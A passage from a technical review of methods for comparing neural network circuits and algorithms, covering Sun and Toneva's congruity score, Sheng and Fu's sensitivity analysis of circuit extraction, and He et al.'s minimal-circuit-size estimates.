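These comparisons assume that b in one network corresponds to b in the other. That is reasonable within a single model. Nam and colleagues could compare tasks by the distance between their mask distributions, and Makou and colleagues could run a circuit from one condition on prompts from another, using common and rare words. (Their test had an 80% chance of detecting a circuit's advantage on its own kind of word only if the advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.) But separately trained models have no shared labels. Swapping two attention heads in a layer, along with their weights, leaves a network's computation unchanged, so the fifth head in one model may have the same function as the ninth in another. Models of different sizes may not even have the same number of heads.

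### Comparing implementations

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to compare two models without having to match their components or describe either model's algorithm. They call all the networks that carry out a given algorithm its implementations. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

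Two algorithms can fit the same network without being equivalent. Méloux and colleagues found four formulas that fitted the same XOR network, so the four sets of implementations overlap, but they may not be identical. To measure partial equivalence, Sun and Toneva take each implementation of either algorithm and find the nearest implementation of the other. The largest of these gaps, known as the Hausdorff distance, is the distance between the two algorithms. Sun and Toneva also define the width of a set as the greatest distance between any two of its members.

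Nobody can list every implementation of an algorithm, so they estimate equivalence with a score called congruity:

1. Make two variants of each model by altering components that seem irrelevant to the behaviour. If those components really are irrelevant, the variants still run the same algorithm.
2. Record each variant's hidden representations, meaning its internal activations, on the same inputs. To measure the distance between two variants, fit the best linear map from each one's representations to the other's and take the larger of the two errors.
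3. Check whether the first model's two variants are at least as close to each other as one of them is to a variant of the second model.
4. Make the same check with the models' roles reversed.
5. Repeat with new variants. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of repetitions in which the two checks succeed, the congruity is $1 - |p_1 + p_2 - 1|$.

If the two families of variants are the same, each check should succeed about half the time, which gives a congruity of 1. If variants of the same model are always closer to each other than to variants of the other model, both shares are 100% and the congruity is 0. Shares of 90% and 80% give a congruity of 0.3.

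Like the energy distance, the score compares the difference between models with the spread within each, but adding the two shares can hide a difference. Suppose all variants of the first model have the same representations, those of the second differ from each other by 1.4, and every variant of one model is 1 away from every variant of the other. The first check always succeeds and the second always fails, so the congruity is a perfect 1 even though the families have no member in common. The energy distance is 2 − 0 − 1.4 = 0.6, which correctly indicates a difference. Reporting $p_1$ and $p_2$ separately would also reveal the difference.

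### Results for known algorithms and for language models

Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on models whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers from 1 to 10 contains each number exactly once. Four begin by sorting the list. One of these then checks whether odd and even numbers alternate. This works because a repeated number would break the alternation, and ten different numbers from 1 to 10 must include them all. The other two algorithms rely on counting or on looking for duplicates. For example, one replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, then looks for repeats.

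They compiled each algorithm into a transformer, then trained 100 variants to match its internal steps as well as its answers. The variants had two to six layers and ranged widely in size, and all 600 models were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups, so the score reflected degrees of similarity as well as exact matches. The 0.43 average appears to include comparisons of each sorting algorithm with itself. If those scored close to 1, different sorting algorithms averaged about 0.24.

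This is good evidence that comparing representations works on such models. It doesn't test the procedure's first step, because these variants came from training new networks to follow a known algorithm, not from altering parts that seemed irrelevant.

The second experiment did use that step, on indirect-object identification in GPT-2 and Pythia models ranging from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium share one circuit and that Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the activations of heads outside the published circuit with those from a prompt in which the two names were swapped. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva conclude that Pythia-2.8B is equivalent to Pythia-160M on this task, so interpreting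 the smaller model would be enough.

The scores agree with the earlier studies, but models in one family share their architecture and much of their training, which could make their representations similar whatever algorithm they use. To separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the family, researchers would need models from one family that use different algorithms, or models from different families that use the same one. Two pairs from different families were exceptions to the pattern. Pythia-160M had unusually high congruity with GPT-2 medium, as did Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small, and Sun and Toneva could only guess at the reason.

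In the third experiment, they compared how GPT-2 does two tasks, predicting the next word in 100 sentences from the web and naming a word's part of speech after a few examples, such as "tree: noun; run: verb". They expected the tasks to be most alike where prediction depends mainly on grammar. Congruity was 0.48 over all predicted tokens and no different for articles and prepositions. It was significantly higher, with a medium effect size, for closing brackets and quotation marks and for punctuation that ends a sentence. The increase was small for opening brackets and for punctuation in general.

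The pattern fits the prediction, but nobody knows which algorithm GPT-2 uses for either task, and Sun and Toneva chose the groups of tokens by intuition. The figure of 0.48 also shows that congruity has no fixed scale. General word prediction scored higher against part-of-speech naming than the sorting algorithms did against each other, though it seems unlikely that the first pair is more alike. A congruity score therefore means little without a control from the same experiment.

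### What the theorems guarantee

Sun and Toneva prove two bounds that relate the distance between two algorithms, $d_{\text{interp}}$, to the distance between the models' representations, $d_{\text{repr}}$:

$$d_{\text{interp}} \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + 2\omega + d_{\text{repr}} + \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta,$$

$$d_{\text{interp}} \ge \frac{d_{\text{repr}} - (\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta)}{\lambda + 1}.$$

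Here $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are the widths of the two sets of implementations, and $\Delta$ limits how much the models' outputs differ. The proofs assume that linear maps can predict the output from each layer's representation and vice versa, with errors of at most $\delta_1$ for the first model and $\delta_2$ for the second. They also assume that the representations reveal the circuit's relevant activity to within $\omega$, and that a small change in the circuit changes the representations by at most $\lambda$ times as much. The first model's architecture must also be able to run the second model's algorithm with representations of this kind.

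By the first bound, two models with similar representations cannot have very different algorithms, provided that each algorithm has a narrow set of implementations. If many dissimilar networks implement an interpretation, the widths are large and the bound guarantees almost nothing. By the second bound, if the representations differ by more than the error terms, the algorithms must differ too.

However, the second bound can never detect a difference. A lemma in the paper's appendix proves that, under the same assumptions, $d_{\text{repr}}$ is at most $\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta$, so the right-hand side of the bound is never above zero. This holds because if every layer is nearly a linear function of the output, two models with nearly the same output must have nearly the same representations. The assumptions therefore exclude the most important case, where two models behave alike but have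 very different internal representations. The support for congruity comes mainly from the experiments.

A third theorem, about the checks in the congruity procedure, gives conditions under which variants of one model will usually be closer to each other than to variants of the other. The argument works only if the distance between the algorithms exceeds the width of the first model's set, which again compares the differences between models with the spread within them.

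Sun and Toneva also calculate how many variants are enough to estimate that width, since a small sample may miss the most unusual ones. If the implementations fall into 20 clusters and a random variant is equally likely to come from each, about 120 variants are enough for a good estimate with 95% confidence. The experiment on GPT-2 and Pythia used ten variants per model.

### Which parts are irrelevant, and at what level

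To make variants, a researcher has to know which components are irrelevant, and that seems to require a circuit. Sun and Toneva reply that the circuit need not be minimal, so the researcher only has to find components that are individually unimportant, which is much easier. But several such components can be essential together. Network M still works if b, c or d alone is removed, but fails if both b and c are removed. Researchers can catch such failures by checking that each variant still does the task.

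A variant can also pass that check and still be misleading. Removing c from M leaves a network that works in the same way as N, so the family of variants for M would include a network without a backup. This may not matter to a researcher who wants to know how the answer is computed, but someone who plans to disable b needs to know whether c can take over.

Every comparison raises the question of what counts as the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva prove that if researchers may describe each model at any level of detail, all models with the same outputs are equivalent, because "turn the input into the output" describes them all. Researchers therefore have to fix the level of detail. In the congruity procedure, they do this implicitly when they choose the alterations. The four sorting algorithms differ only in what they do after sorting. If a researcher treated the final check as irrelevant and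 let it vary, all four would belong to one family. The same two models could therefore be equivalent at one level of detail and different at another.

Linear maps can also miss a difference. Take two networks that run the two XOR programs described earlier, and suppose that one layer in each holds both inputs along with the program's intermediate variables. The first network holds "at least one" and "both", and the second holds "first without second" and "second without first". With true as 1 and false as 0, subtracting "both" from the first input gives "first without second", and adding "first without second" to the second input gives "at least one". Similar sums give the other two variables. Ordinary linear regression would therefore convert each network's representations into the other's without error, although the networks run different programs. (The formal definition limits how much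 a map can stretch the data, so it might leave some error here.)

A linear comparison can also miss a similarity between two models. If one model represents the days of the week as points on a line and another as points on a circle, no linear map turns the line into the circle, even if both models use the days in the same way. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that their measure may not suit curved representations like these. A more flexible map would help, but Sutter and colleagues showed that unrestricted maps can align any network with any algorithm that gives the same outputs.

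### One pair of models, several verdicts

Most researchers still compare circuits directly. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, held the trained models fixed and changed only the analysis, to see which conclusions stayed the same. They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Some proofs needed a single logical rule and others a combination. They mainly compared an ordinary "dense" model with a sparse one, trained with 75% of its weights kept at zero.

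They began with the ten attention heads in each model that had the most connections in the extracted graph. The overlap between the two sets was 66.6% on proofs that both models got right and 55.4% on near misses, which suggests that the models share much of their machinery. But many heads had equal numbers of connections, and the program broke ties by taking whichever head came first in its list. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlaps fell to 2.8% and 2.7%. To see why, imagine that all 1,024 heads tie. The program would pick the first ten in both models and report an overlap of 100%. (The paper's abstract still describes the set of selected heads as stable, which this result contradicts.)

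Low overlap doesn't show that the mechanisms differ either, because heads with different numbers may do the same job in different models. Sheng and Fu therefore also compared groups of connections. These groups are defined partly by layer and by the types of component the connections join, and they don't depend on how the heads are numbered. The table gives the overlap between the ten highest-scoring groups.

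| Extractions compared | Overlap | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Same dense model, extracted twice | 78% | About 60% |
| Same sparse model, extracted twice | 79–80% | 75–77% |
| Dense models with different training seeds | 36–37% | Not reported |
| Sparse models with different training seeds | 55% | Not reported |
| Dense model and sparse model | 14–16% | 14–15% |

The overlap within each model is far higher than the overlap between the dense and sparse models, but this is not good evidence that the two work differently, because random choices would produce the same pattern. When there are few candidates, random choices overlap a great deal. For example, two random selections of ten groups from the same 12 overlap by about 72% on average. The overlap within the sparse model is only about three points above chance, and the overlap between the dense and sparse models is indistinguishable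 from chance. The within-model and between-model figures also come from different training seeds and versions of the extraction program, so subtracting one from the other would not reliably measure the difference.

Raw overlaps can be misleading because the overlap expected by chance differs between models. Before reinforcement learning, dense and sparse models with eight layers overlapped by 14 to 15%, and those with four layers by 40 to 41%. The overlaps expected by chance were 14 to 17% and 38 to 39%, which accounts for almost all of the difference between the two depths.

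Sheng and Fu also tested whether claims about circuit size were more robust. They compared models that had received the same reinforcement learning after earlier training on single-rule proofs only, on combined proofs only, or on a curriculum that moved from single-rule to combined proofs. Counting each attention head's queries and keys as one node instead of two changed the share of nodes selected in the curriculum models by at most 5.5 percentage points on average. This choice never changed the ranking of the three groups, but other choices did. The "core circuit" is the set of components that a learned mask keeps because they preserve the model's predictions, and the "pruning graph" is the smallest tested graph whose loss (prediction error) stays below a limit.

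| Graph | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core circuit | Curriculum | Combined only | Single-rule only |
| Pruning graph, loss limit 0.08 to 0.20 | Combined only | Curriculum | Single-rule only |
| Pruning graph, loss limit 0.04 | Combined only | Single-rule only | Curriculum |

Whether the curriculum models have the smallest circuits, the largest or neither therefore depends on the graph and the limit. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers state which graph they extracted, what threshold they used, how they broke ties, how much overlap they would expect by chance and at what level they compared circuits.

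Researchers can run the same kind of intervention on any model and compare the effects on behaviour, without matching the models' components. In the curriculum models, 34% or 16% of the core circuit for combined proofs, depending on the variety of the training data, lay outside the circuits for the rules involved. In the other models, the share was at most 5.4%. Ablating the components outside the rule circuits in one sparse model reduced its accuracy on combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the type of proof, while its accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher. The effects varied considerably between models, and some types of proof were unaffected.

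### Comparing the size of the smallest circuit

Two models can also be compared by a property of the whole passing set that doesn't depend on which circuit a search returns. He et al. use the size of the smallest set of components that carries the answer. They calculated it exactly for 30 small recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time. All 30 could tell with perfect accuracy whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones. The smallest set had two units in ten networks, three in 19 and four in the remaining one.

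For larger models, He and colleagues tested claims about the size of the smallest set of heads that works, adding new interventions until the evidence limited the chance of a false claim to 5%. Showing that a set of a given size works requires only one example, which took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions to confirm. Showing that no smaller set works requires ruling out all of them, and ruling out every pair of heads in a model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. They established the exact size in six of 16 combinations of model and task. For recalling capital cities, a model with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads, while models from the same family with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters needed exactly three. All three models were at least 99.9% accurate.

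The size of the smallest passing set depends on the threshold for passing. The five models that differed only in their random seed all needed two heads when swapping the heads' activations had to change the answer more than 90% of the time. At 95%, some needed three. At the 95% threshold, one language model went from needing two heads to three and back during the second half of its training, because its best pair's score fell below the threshold and then rose above it again. A difference of one head may therefore reflect a very small difference in scores, so researchers should report how close the best smaller set came to passing.

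A difference in circuit size doesn't prove a difference in algorithm either. Sun and Toneva cite earlier work in which larger Pythia models used more components to carry out the same algorithm. The three models that recall capitals would be a useful test of congruity, because they belong to one family but differ in the size of their smallest circuit. High scores between all three would suggest they run one algorithm with different numbers of heads. If the two models that need three heads matched each other but not the third model, shared family could not explain the match, because the third model belongs to the same family.
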